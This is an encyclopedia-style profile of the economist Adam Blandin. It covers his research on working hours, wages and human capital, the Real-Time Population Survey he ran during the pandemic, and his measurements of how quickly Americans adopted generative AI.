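# Adam Blandin: from research on working hours to measuring the use of generative AI

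## Training and early research on skills, hours and pay (to 2022)

Adam Blandin is an American macroeconomist and labor economist at Vanderbilt University. His best-known work is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults that he and the economist Alexander Bick started in 2020. Since 2024 they have used it to measure how many Americans use generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. Before that, Blandin studied why people work the hours they do, and how hours and skills affect pay.

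Blandin received his doctorate in 2016 from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Arizona State University, according to *Adam Blandin*, his entry in RePEc's online index of economists. He then became an assistant professor in the business school of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) in Richmond. In those years he was also a regular visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, according to Vanderbilt University's page *Adam Blandin*. He later moved to Vanderbilt.

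His early papers often use the terms labor supply and human capital. Labor supply is how much people choose to work at the pay on offer, including whether they work at all. Human capital is the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can earn. Each affects the other, because skilled people earn more per hour and people who expect to work more hours have more to gain from learning a skill.

### Skills, taxes and college

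The first journal article listed on Adam Blandin's EconPapers page, from 2016, is about adverse selection, a problem that arises when one side of a bargain knows something the other doesn't, as when insurance buyers know their own risks better than the insurer does. Blandin wrote it with John Boyd and Edward Prescott, a joint winner of the 2004 Nobel prize in economics. In a well-known model of such a market, by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, competition may not lead to a stable set of contracts. Blandin, Boyd and Prescott worked out an equilibrium for economies with mutual organizations, which are owned by their members. They proved that this equilibrium always exists in this class of economies, and that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

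He then turned to human capital and the question of how people get better at their jobs, which matters for taxes. Economists have two standard answers. Under learning by doing, people gain skill simply by working. In Yoram Ben-Porath's model, learning competes with producing, so workers have to give up some paid time now for higher earnings later. In *Learning by Doing and Ben-Porath* (2018), Blandin showed that the two models imply different patterns of earnings growth over a career. In the Ben-Porath model, workers stop investing in skills as they age because too few working years remain to make the effort worthwhile, so differences in earnings growth between workers fade. Under learning by doing, these differences persist because everyone who works keeps learning automatically.

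The two models also imply different tax rates. A high tax rate on top earners lowers the reward for becoming one, and Blandin found that this depresses skill more in the Ben-Porath model. The top rate that raises the most revenue is 10 percentage points lower in that model. He and William Peterman found a larger gap, 28 points, for taxes on capital. Compared with a model in which skills simply grow with age, the best capital tax is 12 points higher if people learn by doing and 16 points lower if they must choose between learning and working. Both assumptions about learning are common in macroeconomics.

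*Human Capital and the Social Security Tax Cap* (2021) examined a proposal that politicians debate, which is to remove the ceiling on earnings subject to the payroll tax that funds Social Security, the US public pension system. Blandin calculated that removing it would bring Social Security considerably more money but reduce federal income tax revenue, partly because people would invest less in skills that had become less profitable. Across both taxes, the change would not raise enough to cover the cost of an aging population.

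Blandin and Christopher Herrington studied where skills come from. Between 1995 and 2015, the share of Americans completing college rose from 22.9 to 33.5 percent, but trends differed greatly by family background. In their 2022 paper on family heterogeneity, they attribute half of the rise to investment in children before college and find that changes in the mix of family types also mattered. In their model, subsidizing this early investment in families with few resources raises college completion and lifetime earnings more than tuition subsidies or cash do.

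All of these results come from models, and the tax results in particular depend on the assumptions made about learning. His next large project started from a pattern in the data.

### Two facts about the working week

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey from which the US government calculates the official unemployment rate. It also records how many hours people usually work in a week and, for part of the sample each month, what they usually earn. Dividing earnings by hours gives hourly pay. *Hours and Wages* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2022) pools these records from September 1995 to August 2007. Bick, Blandin and Rogerson kept men aged 25 to 64 with one job who were neither self-employed nor in school. They dropped every record in which statisticians had filled in missing hours or earnings, which left more than half a million observations. They concentrated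 on men because their model leaves out the decision whether to work at all, though they report similar patterns for women.

Over 60 percent of the men usually worked 40 to 44 hours a week, and nearly all of those reported exactly 40. More than 20 percent worked 50 hours or more, and they supplied 28 percent of all the hours. Only about 4 percent worked less than 35.

The second, odder fact is that average hourly pay rises with hours up to about 50 and then falls, even after adjusting for age, education, union membership, state and other factors. Men working 55 hours earn about as much per hour as men working 40, while men working 65 hours earn about as much per hour as men working 35, roughly 10 percent below the 40-hour level. Weekly earnings are therefore almost flat beyond 50 hours. The same pattern appears among young and old workers, at every level of education and in six other datasets.

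People who overstate their hours appear to earn less per hour than they do, because their earnings are divided by too many hours. Bick and colleagues checked reported hours against time diaries, in which people account for a single day, and found that men who reported long weeks did overstate them, by about five hours among those claiming 65 to 69. But the overstatement stayed between 6.5 and 8.5 percent for men reporting 50 to 69 hours, so it lowers measured hourly pay throughout that range but does not explain why hourly pay falls as hours rise. The decline also remained when they averaged each man's hours and earnings over two interviews a year apart, or over five years in other surveys, so it does not come only from salaried men interviewed during a busy month.

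The exception to this pattern is men on an hourly wage, whose pay per hour hardly drops after 50 hours, while that of salaried men falls steeply. Salaried men make up 74 percent of those working long hours, compared with 47 percent of the whole sample, so the average mostly reflects their pay.

### The kink at 40 hours

A textbook model of labor supply has pay proportional to hours: work 10 percent more, earn 10 percent more. Such a model can match the average and the spread of hours and wages perfectly well. It cannot produce the crowd at 40 or the hump at 50. Bick, Blandin and Rogerson therefore let the elasticity of earnings with respect to hours, the percentage by which earnings rise when hours rise by 1 percent, change along the working week. A worker's weekly pay is his productivity multiplied by

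E(h) = A(h) × h^θ(h)

where h is usual weekly hours, θ(h) is the elasticity, and A(h) is a scaling factor that prevents pay from jumping where θ changes. For men aged 50 to 54 with a high school education, θ is 1.40 below 40 hours, 0.058 from 40 up to 50, and 0.034 from 50 on. The break at 40 is what they call a kink.

Take a man who earns $30 an hour in a 40-hour week. The formula gives him this choice:

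| Usual weekly hours | Weekly pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $802 | $26.74 |
| 40 | $1,200 | $30.00 |
| 50 | $1,216 | $24.31 |
| 60 | $1,223 | $20.39 |

If he goes from 40 to 50 hours a week, his weekly pay rises by only 1.3 percent, or about $16, and his hourly pay falls by almost 20 percent. If he goes down to 30 hours, he works a quarter less but earns a third less. This helps explain why men with quite different feelings about work would all end up at 40 hours.

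In the raw averages, men who work 50 hours still earn slightly more per hour than men who work 40. In the model, this is a selection effect, because the men who work long weeks tend to be more productive. For example, a man who could earn $40 an hour at 40 hours might accept about $32 an hour to work 50. Comparing him with a man who earns $30 an hour at 40 hours would show higher pay at 50, even though either man would lose a fifth of his hourly pay by going from 40 hours to 50. Bick and colleagues estimate a correlation of −0.33 between productivity and distaste for work. They consider the negative sign natural, since people who expect to work a lot have more reason to build skills.

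Values from 1.4 to 1.9 fitted the data about equally well, so Blandin and his co-authors used 1.40, from an earlier study by Daniel Aaronson and Eric French. That study had used Social Security rules to measure how pay changes when older men cut their hours. The two values above 40 hours are estimates, but they depend on an assumption about tastes for work. If those tastes could have any distribution, the textbook model would fit every worker exactly, because one could suppose that a great many people happen to want 40 hours. Blandin and his co-authors require tastes to vary smoothly, so the pay schedule has to account for the large number of people working 40 hours.

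They also assume that workers choose their hours freely. If an employer will not hire anyone for 47 hours, the model treats this as low pay for 47 hours. That is defensible for someone who can search the whole labor market, but less so for someone who would have to change jobs to change their hours. The penalty therefore should not be read as a description of what any one employer pays.

The schedule is fairly similar for other groups. For men with more than a bachelor's degree, the loss from moving to 50 hours is almost 18 percent, only slightly smaller than for the main group. Blandin and his coauthors also accounted for rewards that earnings data don't capture, such as a better title or office, and still found a large penalty for long hours. They suggest that it comes from fatigue and from the need to work at the same time as colleagues, customers and suppliers. Danish data lend some support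 to the second explanation. The most common working week in Denmark is 37 hours, and the Danish curve looks like the American one shifted five hours toward shorter weeks.

The kink matters for much other research because a small raise or tax increase gives people working 40 hours too little reason to change their hours. In CPS interviews a year apart, 16.3 percent of men working exactly 40 hours had changed their usual hours, compared with 63.0 percent of those working fewer hours and 64.6 percent of those working more. Some of that difference may come from inaccurate reporting by people with irregular weeks, but the gap is similar for changes of more than five hours.

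Economists often infer how much people care about leisure from how little they react to a change in pay or taxes. Bick and colleagues argue that this inference can be badly wrong, because a worker at the kink may be quite willing to change his hours but have no good opportunity to do so. They repeated a standard estimate of how strongly hours respond to temporary wage changes, and got 0.25 for men averaging 37 to 43 hours a week and 0.62 for men working 50 or more. The standard errors are too large for the difference to be conclusive. In simulations, a new tax bracket caused about a tenth as much clustering of incomes at the bracket's edge as the textbook model predicts with the same preferences for leisure.

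One of their illustrations is harder to believe. In their model, a man working 40 hours a week who receives an outside income of twice his earnings for life does not cut his hours, whereas in the textbook model he cuts them by 38 percent. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that income is equivalent to a windfall of about $2 million. Many people would presumably quit, but their model does not include that option.

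### A rival account: fixed costs and bargaining

A few months after the paper appeared, Del Rey, Naval and Silva (2022) offered another explanation of the hump. *Hours and wages* drops the assumption that a competitive market sets the schedule and instead has each worker bargain with a firm over pay and hours together. The firm pays a fixed cost to train a worker it hires, and a worker who doesn't reach an agreement bears the cost of continuing to search for a job. Both costs lower the wage, because the firm passes on part of the training cost and the search cost makes the worker more willing to settle.

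When a worker wants shorter hours, two effects push the hourly wage up. Output per hour rises, because in this model each additional hour produces less than the one before, and a worker who values free time highly also asks for more per hour. But the fixed costs are spread over fewer hours, which pushes the wage down, and in a short enough week this outweighs the other two effects. Hourly pay is therefore low in short weeks, and also in long weeks, where the last hours produce little. Del Rey and colleagues count it as an advantage that the model accounts for the lower hourly pay of part-time workers without assuming that productivity rises with the length of the week. They cite earlier work by John Pencavel, who found constant returns to hours in shorter weeks and diminishing returns above 48 hours.

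With training costs of 14 percent of a year's wages, their curve follows the American one closely, though it peaks near 45 hours instead of 50. The fit is less impressive than it looks because they set two of the parameters to match pay at 30 and 65 hours, so only the middle of the curve tests the model. One of those parameters also implies that a man working 30 hours produces about 98 percent of what he would produce in 40, which is hard to believe of most jobs. Del Rey and colleagues leave the large number of people working 40 hours outside the scope of their paper.

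Fixed costs may well explain part of the hump, particularly on its part-time side, but only the kink accounts for both facts. The two models differ little on long weeks, since in both of them hours beyond 40 add almost nothing to a worker's pay or output.

### Hours over a working life

One possible reason people work 60 hours a week is that the reward comes later. In a preliminary draft of *Hours and Wages* from November 2018, Bick, Blandin and Rogerson set out to study the effect of hours on future wages as well as current ones. In the published version, they estimated only the current effect, using men in their early fifties because they have little future career to invest in. They took up the effect on future wages in *Hours Worked and Lifetime Earnings Inequality* (2024), which they have since revised several times. EconPapers lists the latest version under 2026.

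To study whole careers, they used a US government survey that has followed people born between 1957 and 1964 since 1979, and assembled yearly hours and earnings from age 25 to 55 for 6,261 of them. The typical man worked 2,189 hours a year over those three decades and the typical woman 1,761. The middle half of men spanned a range of 525 hours a year, wider than the gap between the typical man and woman. Those with the lowest hours had mostly worked fewer years, while those with the highest had worked longer weeks, averaging 65 hours in the top group.

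Men with 10 percent more lifetime hours had about 14 percent more lifetime earnings. If extra hours merely added pay at a constant rate, the figure would be 10. Controlling for scores on an aptitude test brings it down only to about 13. This does not prove that long hours cause high pay, since people with good prospects may choose to work more, and the authors say as much. To separate the two they went back to the Ben-Porath model from Blandin's earlier work, in which next year's human capital is

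(1 − δ)x + α(xs)^φ

Here x is current human capital, s is the time spent learning, α is ability to learn, δ is the share of skill that fades each year, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each further hour of learning less productive. A skill pays off in every later hour of work, so someone who expects to work 60 hours a week gets 50% more from it than someone who expects to work 40, and has more reason to learn.

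The full model adds luck, differences in ability and differences in the taste for work. Bick and colleagues fitted it to men with steady careers, about 80 percent of the men in their sample. When they removed the differences in hours, inequality in lifetime earnings, measured as the variance of log lifetime earnings, fell by 18.3 percent. In the April 2025 version, roughly half of that effect came through human capital. The abstract on Blandin's *Working Papers* page, which accompanies an August 2025 draft, gives a range of a third to a half, so this share is less certain than the total effect.

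Bick and colleagues cite a similar study by Fillmore and Gallen in which removing differences in taste cut earnings inequality at age 44 by 75 percent, compared with 19 percent in their own model. They think the gap probably arises because the other study leaves out shocks to skills and tastes, and so attributes to hours what is really luck. "Taste" in this work includes health, family demands and social norms as well as any liking for work, so some of the people who worked few hours over their lives may have had little choice.

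## A labor survey built for the pandemic (2020 to 2023)

The CPS is normally fast enough, but in spring 2020 it was too slow. Its interviewers ask about one week in each month, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the results about three weeks later. Much of the US economy had shut down by mid-March because of COVID-19, but the latest job figures covered March 8–14, before most of the job losses. The next figures, for April 12–18, would not come out until May 8.

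Blandin and Bick, who was then at Arizona State University, already knew the CPS from their work on "Hours and Wages". In VCU News' *How a VCU economist's project provided essential data early in the pandemic*, Blandin recalled that "it just seemed crazy that we would have to wait two months" to learn how many people had lost their jobs, and said they wanted to be involved in what was happening. They went from the idea to the first numbers in only a few weeks.

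According to the Real-Time Population Survey's website, they questioned 1,118 people on April 8 and 9, 2020, about the week of March 29 to April 4. *Employer Reallocation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), their fullest account of the survey, gives April 15 as the date they released the results. The second wave covered the same week as the next BLS report, and they published the results on April 24, two weeks before the government. Blandin told Richmond Magazine that they could move this fast because it was "just a two-man operation", with some help from research assistants.

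Karel Mertens, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, soon joined them. The three announced a partnership with the bank in May 2020, in *Real-time survey to provide timelier labor market data in era of COVID-19*. With some funding from the bank, Bick and Blandin ran the survey about twice a month through September 2020 and then monthly until June 2021, for a total of 22 waves.

### How the survey works

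People have little reason to trust a new survey, so Bick and Blandin built theirs around the CPS, an approach they call scaffolding. They copied the CPS questions on demographics and work in the same order and, where practical, word for word. The order matters because CPS interviewers use more than a dozen questions to place each person in one of five groups, rather than simply asking whether they are unemployed. The groups are: at work, absent from a job, on layoff, looking for work, or outside the labor force.

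The CPS uses a random sample of about 60,000 households, while Bick and Blandin recruited respondents through Qualtrics, a commercial survey company that gives researchers access to online panels of about 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys. They set quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, children, region and household income. For example, once about 1,000 of a planned 2,000 responses have come from women, the software stops accepting women. Qualtrics could usually collect 2,000 to 3,000 responses in two to four days. Respondents also answered for a spouse or partner living with them, which increased the number of people in the sample by about 60 percent at no cost.

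Qualtrics charged $5 per completed survey, and the respondent received $1.50 to $2.50 of that. A ten-minute survey of 1,500 people cost $7,500. Bick and Blandin compared this with the prices of two institutional panels in May 2022. The Understanding America Study at the University of Southern California charged $39,500 for a survey of that size, and RAND's American Life Panel charged $42,000. For the higher price, researchers get a panel recruited by random sampling, whose members can answer again years later.

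Quotas are rough, so Bick and Blandin then calculate survey weights, which make some respondents count for more and others for less so that the sample matches the population. They use a method called raking, which corrects one characteristic at a time. If women make up 60 percent of a sample but 50 percent of the population, each woman gets a weight of 5/6 and each man a weight of 5/4. That may throw off the balance of education levels, so the algorithm corrects education next, which slightly disturbs the balance of the sexes. It repeats these corrections until every characteristic closely matches its target, which comes from the CPS.

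However, weights correct only for the characteristics used to build them. They can give college-educated women in their thirties the right share of the sample, but the women in that group who take online surveys may still differ from those who don't. If people who have just lost a job have more time for paid surveys, a panel may contain too many of them at every age and level of education, and demographic weights will not correct the excess.

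Bick and Blandin compare their results with the Current Population Survey (CPS) wherever both surveys ask the same thing. They copied only part of the CPS, which left room for their own questions, such as how often people commuted and whether they had changed employers. They asked about February 2020 as well as the previous week, because they could not follow the same people over time.

### The first tests

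The second wave served as a public forecast of the April jobs report. In VoxEU's *Real-time labour market estimates during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak*, Bick and Blandin estimated that the share of adults aged 18 to 64 with a job had fallen from 72.7 percent in mid-March to 55.8 percent in mid-April, with a margin of error of about two points. The BLS later published a figure of 62.7 percent.

Some of the difference came from a government error. CPS interviewers had recorded more than 7 million people as employed but absent from work because of the coronavirus, which the BLS said was a misclassification. Employers with no work for them had sent many of these people home, and under the CPS rules interviewers should have asked them the questions for people on layoff. Counting the whole group as not employed lowers the official employment rate to 59.0 percent, which is still above the RPS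 estimate's margin of error. Bick and Blandin were right that employment had collapsed, but they overstated the fall, estimating 17 points compared with 10 in the official figures and almost 14 in the corrected ones.

The survey did worse in its next comparison with the CPS. On May 22, *Real-Time Population Survey (RPS)* (2020), a Dallas Fed release, reported an employment rate of 52.1 percent for mid-May. Its headline said the rate had ticked lower, though the drop from the previous wave was not statistically significant. The CPS showed that employment had already begun to recover by then, rising to 64.6 percent. The Dallas Fed pointed out that CPS interviewers had again misclassified absent workers, this time about 5 million. Judging by the April correction, this error explains less than 3 points of the gap of more than 12 points between the two surveys.

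The RPS showed the recovery in its next wave, for May 24–30, when the rate rose to 56.6 percent. "In short, the economic recovery is underway," Blandin said in VCU News' *Employment beginning to rebound, new survey shows*. Although the survey was designed to provide early data, it showed the turning point two weeks late. He and Bick called the mid-May divergence an important question for future research.

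Bick and Blandin found part of the answer in their own questionnaire. CPS interviewers first ask whether a person did any work for pay or profit last week, and they ask about having a job only if the answer is no. Bick and Blandin had asked about having a job first, because that order seemed more natural online, and they counted anyone who reported having no job as not employed. Someone who had done a few hours of paid babysitting might not call that a job, and would then count as employed in the CPS but not in the RPS.

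In July 2020 they ran both versions side by side. The CPS wording raised the employment rate from 57.7 to 61.9 percent, which accounted for two fifths of the gap between the two surveys. They adopted the CPS wording and revised all their earlier results, as the Dallas Fed announced that month.

Much of the remaining gap came from who was taking the survey. Employment in February 2020 looked about right in the RPS, but too many respondents had recently lost their jobs. In October 2020 Bick and Blandin began weighting respondents by whether they had been at work a month earlier, which they could compare with the previous CPS. That still left too many people on layoff, so in April 2021 they added layoffs in the previous month to the weights, as *Addendum Wave 20* (2021) explains. With demographic weights alone, the RPS employment rate averaged 5.7 percentage points below the official one. The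 final weights cut the difference to 0.5 points.

Even with the new weights, the surveys from late April and early May 2020 remained outliers, and the first May survey now showed employment above the official rate. By 2021, the RPS and the official survey agreed closely on employment. The table gives the share of adults aged 18 to 64 with a job, using the original RPS figures rather than later revisions.

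| Week | RPS | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| April 12–18, 2020 | 55.8% | 62.7% (59.0% corrected) |
| May 10–16, 2020 | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| May 9–15, 2021 | 71.1% | 70.9% |

The agreement in 2021 is less impressive than it looks, because the weights already included the previous month's official employment figures, and employment usually changes little in a month. Hours, pay and industry are better tests, because Bick and Blandin did not weight on them. For February 2020, the average working week was 40.6 hours in the RPS and 39.2 in the CPS. Average earnings were nearly identical, though earnings varied more in the RPS. The industry figures matched less closely. In the RPS, 12.7 percent of workers chose "other services", compared with 4.9 percent in the CPS, perhaps because they did not know which industry their job belonged to.

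The survey's unemployment rate also stayed above the official rate, at 7.2 percent against 5.6 percent in mid-May 2021, according to the Dallas Fed. Part of the gap may come from the CPS, whose interviewers return to the same households for months. People may learn that they get fewer questions if they say they are not looking for work. Unemployment is higher in first interviews than in the CPS as a whole, and Bick and Blandin calculated that this could account for 39 percent of the gap.

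They also compared how closely the RPS and other online surveys matched the CPS on the share of adults at work. The RPS differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point, the Census Bureau's much larger Pulse survey by 1.2, and the Understanding America Study by 4.3. A cheap commercial panel can evidently do as well as an expensive random one, at least with good weights. But the RPS figures in this comparison include all the later corrections, so they don't show how accurate the survey was when policymakers first saw it.

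### Workers who changed employers

The pandemic survey's most striking result concerns whether people returned to their old jobs after the shutdowns. The official data from the CPS showed people going back to work, but not whether they were going back to the same jobs. CPS interviewers question a household for four months, stop for eight and then return for four more, and they do not ask whether anyone changed employers during the break. A separate set of questions about time with an employer runs only every two years.

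Whether workers return to their previous jobs matters because workers and employers need time to find out if they suit each other. Little is lost if everyone returns, but otherwise many good matches may end permanently.

By March 2021, 37.2 percent of the people employed in February 2020 had left their employer. Of the original group, 26.2 percent were working for a new employer and 11.0 percent had no job. These figures include people who left by choice. In CPS data for alternate years from 1997 to 2019, an average of 18.7 percent left their employer within a year, and the share with a new employer never exceeded 13.1 percent. The share without a job was no higher than in the 2009 recession, so the pandemic was unusual for the number of people who changed employers.

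Most of the workers who left their employers had not been there long. Among people who had been with their employer for two years or less, 60.7 percent had left, compared with 16.2 percent of those who had stayed at least ten years. But long-serving workers who left had more trouble finding work again. A year into the pandemic, 44.2 percent of them had no job, compared with 24.7 percent of the short-tenure workers who left.

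Bick and Blandin could check only part of this against the CPS, where 88.8 percent of people with a job in February 2020 also had one a year later, compared with 89.7 percent in the RPS. They could not check how many had a new employer. The panel had attracted too many people with recent job losses, and the weights correct for whether those people were working a month earlier but not for whether they had returned to their old employer. The 26.2 percent may therefore be somewhat too high, but about half of the reported moves would have to be spurious to bring it down to the earlier maximum.

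The economist Steven Davis cited the survey in testimony to a U.S. House committee. Robert Kaplan, then president of the Dallas Fed, cited it in 2021 when he warned that the labor force might recover more slowly than people expected. VCU News wrote that the survey "directly affected government policy", but the examples it gave were these citations.

### Work from home and migration

Surveys of remote work are hard to compare because "working from home" can mean anything from never visiting the office to answering email after dinner. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020), in *Work from Home Before and After the COVID-19 Outbreak*, avoided the phrase by asking people how many days they had worked last week and how many they had commuted. They counted every workday without a commute as work from home, even if the person worked in a coffee shop. They updated the paper as new waves came in, and eventually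 had more than 66,000 observations.

In February 2020, people worked from home on 14.4 percent of workdays. The share rose to 39.6 percent in May and was still 28.5 percent in June 2021, after vaccines had become widely available. The increase was very uneven. Almost half of workers with a bachelor's degree worked entirely from home in May 2020, compared with 14.2 percent of those with no more than a high school education.

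The three economists checked these answers against Google's data on workplace visits, which come from phone locations. Commutes in the RPS followed a similar path. They fell steeply, recovered substantially by summer 2020 and then stayed below their pre-pandemic level. The survey can also distinguish someone working at home from someone who has lost a job, which phone data can't do. In June 2021 commuting was still down by about a fifth. Roughly three quarters of that shortfall came from working at home, and most of the rest came from lower employment.

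Other surveys gave different estimates of how many people worked from home. Barrero, Bloom and Davis, who also used commercial online panels, found that 42 percent of workers were working from home in June 2021. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to samples and methods. In the CPS, the share who said they were working from home because of the pandemic fell from 23.9 percent in December 2020 to 14.7 percent in June 2021, while the closest RPS measure stayed at about 24 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that many people were still working from home but no longer gave the pandemic as the reason, which is plausible but hard to prove.

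Bick and colleagues also studied whether the increase in working from home would last. Some people could always have worked from home and did so in 2020 only to avoid infection, so they would presumably go back. Others had wanted to work from home earlier, but their employers would not let them. Almost two thirds of those who started working from home during the pandemic said they had commuted every day before it mainly because their employer required it. Using a model fitted to the survey, Bick and colleagues attributed three quarters of the increase that remained in June 2021 to new arrangements for this second group. They predicted that the share of people working entirely from home would settle at 14.6 percent, about twice the level before the pandemic.

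That forecast has held up well. *Work from Home and Migration* (2024, last revised in June 2026), by Bick, Blandin, Mertens and Hannah Rubinton, reports that full-time work from home has stabilized at twice its earlier rate. In census data, people who work from home are 40 to 50 percent more likely to move to another metropolitan area than similar people who commute, and they tend to choose cheaper cities. The four economists estimate that remote work accounts for about half of the rise in such moves between 2019 and 2021–2024.

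People who want to move may look for remote jobs, which would produce the same pattern. The census data can't settle this because they don't show whether a person used to commute, but the RPS does. Commuters who switched to working from home moved more often than those who kept commuting. Bick and colleagues then used changes in employers' remote-work policies to isolate switches that workers had probably not chosen, and again found more moves. This is good evidence that remote work itself leads people to move, although some employers may have relaxed their rules for workers who already wanted to move.

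### Vanderbilt and the St. Louis Fed

Both founders of the survey changed jobs in 2022. Bick joined the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in June, according to his CV, *Alexander Bick* (2025). Blandin moved from VCU to Vanderbilt that fall as an assistant professor, as the university had announced in April in *Economics faculty hires for 2022-23 academic year* (2022). The papers on employer changes and work from home appeared in journals in July and October 2023. Bick and Blandin kept working together on the survey and added questions about generative AI in 2024.

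## The first national counts of generative AI use (2024 to early 2025)

By 2024, several experiments had found that generative AI helped people do some kinds of work faster, but nobody had a good count of how many Americans used it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, the Harvard economist David Deming said he had read both that the technology was mostly hype and that it was the next big thing. He had leaned toward the skeptics, according to WBHM's *Americans are using AI at fairly high rates*. Bick and Blandin had a survey they could easily add questions to, and they and Deming wrote a set on generative AI.

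They tried out the questions in June 2024, ran the full set in August with 5,014 responses, and repeated it in November with 5,329. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, give the price as $6.90 per completed survey, so the August wave cost about $35,000. The Harvard Skills Lab funded the surveys, according to an interview with Blandin in Vanderbilt University's *Research Snapshot* (2024). A later version of the paper also credits the Walmart Foundation with part of the funding.

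Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then said whether they had heard of it. About a quarter had not, so they skipped the remaining questions and counted as non-users. Of the rest, employed people answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and all answered a similar question about use outside a job. The wording of the job question follows one that CPS interviewers first asked in 1984, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" People who said yes also reported how often and for how long they used AI, which products they used and what for.

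### Who used it in August 2024

The August wave produced several adoption rates, which news reports did not always keep apart.

| Measure | Share of | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI for any purpose | all adults aged 18 to 64 | 39.4% |
| Uses it outside work | all adults aged 18 to 64 | 32.7% |
| Uses it for their job | workers | 28.0% |
| Used it for their job last week | workers | 24.2% |
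| Used it for their job every workday last week | workers | 10.6% |

The question "Do you use" sets no time limit, so someone who uses ChatGPT once a month can answer yes. Asking about last week excludes such occasional users and lowers the share of workers from 28 to 24 percent. The 39 percent figure is higher partly because it includes private use. It is also a share of all adults in this age range, not just workers. About 74 percent of these adults had a job, so 28 percent of workers is about 21 percent of adults. Subtracting use outside work from total use leaves 6.7 percent of adults who used AI only for their job. Roughly two thirds of the people who used it at work therefore also used it elsewhere.

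At work, 32 percent of men used generative AI, compared with 23 percent of women. About a third of workers under 40 used it, but 17 percent of those aged 50 or over did. The rate was about 40 percent among college graduates and 20 percent among everyone else. Computer and mathematical jobs and management had the highest rates, at just under 50 percent, and personal services such as cleaning and food preparation had the lowest, at 12.5 percent. Among blue-collar workers the rate was 22 percent. Women were about 8 points less likely to use AI than men of similar age and education in the same broad occupation, so differences in occupation do not explain the gap between the sexes.

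Of the 27 percent of workers who said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI, 83 percent did so, compared with 7 percent of other workers. Encouragement may cause use, but employers may also encourage it mainly where it is useful or where their staff already use it. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5.4 percent of firms reported using AI in February 2024. Bick and colleagues found that people in large firms used it somewhat more, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference between that figure and the share of workers who used it. They concluded that many workers had started using it on their own.

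They also compared use with exposure scores, which predict how much of an occupation AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had made these scores by judging whether language models could save a lot of time on each task. Across broad occupation groups, the correlation between predicted exposure and actual use was 0.67. Managers used AI more than predicted, and office and administrative staff used it less.

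### Checks against other surveys

People who take paid surveys online may be more comfortable with new technology than others, even after weighting. The raw sample contained too many managers, who were among the heaviest users, so the team also weighted by occupation.

For the February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues added their AI questions to the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which Barrero, Bloom and Davis run with a different online panel. In December 2024, 40.7 percent of its respondents used generative AI, compared with 39.6 percent in the RPS for August and November combined. The figures for use at work were 27.1 and 26.5 percent. The similar figures make it unlikely that the result was peculiar to one company's panel, but both panels consist of people who take surveys online.

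Most other surveys at the time asked only about ChatGPT, so the team used its list of products to compare ChatGPT use alone. In an April 2024 survey by the polling company YouGov, 18 percent of US adults used ChatGPT at least weekly. In the RPS, 19 percent had used it in the previous week. The best test is a Pew Research Center survey, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27 percent of its respondents aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent who reported using it in the RPS. The comparison is not exact, because Pew asked about any past use, which should give a higher number, and asked at least six months earlier, which should give a lower one. Still, if online panels had badly inflated the count, the gap would probably have been larger.

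The order of the questions affected the results more than the choice of panel did. The team later changed that order and revised its 2024 results. In the October 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the overall adoption rate for late 2024 is 45 percent instead of nearly 40, and the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week is 27 percent instead of 23. The check with the second panel could not have revealed this problem because it used the same questions. The revised figures are the better ones to compare with later years, because with the original figures part of the apparent growth comes from the change in question order.

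### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Because the team copied the old CPS questions, they could compare generative AI with the personal computer and the internet at a similar age. They counted each technology's age from the release of its first mass-market product. For generative AI this was ChatGPT, and for the personal computer it was the IBM PC, the first computer to sell more than a million units. The internet had no single product, so they used April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and allowed the internet to carry commercial traffic. In a footnote, they disclose that they chose the dates partly from ChatGPT's answers.

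| Technology | Starting date | Years until measured | Overall use | Use at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981 | 3 | 20% | 25% |
| Internet | April 1995 | 2 | 20% | no separate figure |
| Generative AI | November 2022 | 2 | 39.4% | 28.0% |

The PC's start date is debatable, because the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale in 1977. Counting from 1977 instead of 1981 would make 1984 the PC's seventh year and AI's lead even larger, so the choice of 1981 did not favor AI. The PC also had an extra year to spread, since nobody asked the CPS question before 1984. The internet figure is less comparable than the computer figure because it comes from the International Telecommunication Union, which estimates use partly from subscriber numbers.

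The team wrote in the abstract of their first draft, from September 2024, that Americans had adopted generative AI faster than the PC and the internet. That was true of overall use, but in the same draft they described the rates at work as similar. In January 2025 they rewrote the abstract of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* to say that generative AI had been adopted as fast as the PC at work, and faster than both the PC and the internet overall. With the November responses added, the rate at work was 26.5 percent, only slightly above the PC's 25 percent. The new wording is more accurate, and the change matters because the economic argument depends mainly on what people do at work.

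AI's lead over the PC in adoption came almost entirely from use outside work. In late 2024, 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside work, whereas 5 percent had used a computer at home in 1984. A home computer was a large purchase, while ChatGPT had a free version that ran on devices people already owned. Deming similarly told the Harvard Gazette that the PC and the internet were base layers that made AI easy to adopt. The speed of adoption is therefore a poor guide to how useful the technology is, and Bick and colleagues caution that similar adoption rates at work need not mean similar benefits.

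The early users of the two technologies were similar in most other respects. As with generative AI, college graduates in 1984 were about twice as likely as other workers to use computers at work, and use rose with earnings until roughly the 80th percentile. The main exception was that more women than men used computers at work, because so many secretaries had them.

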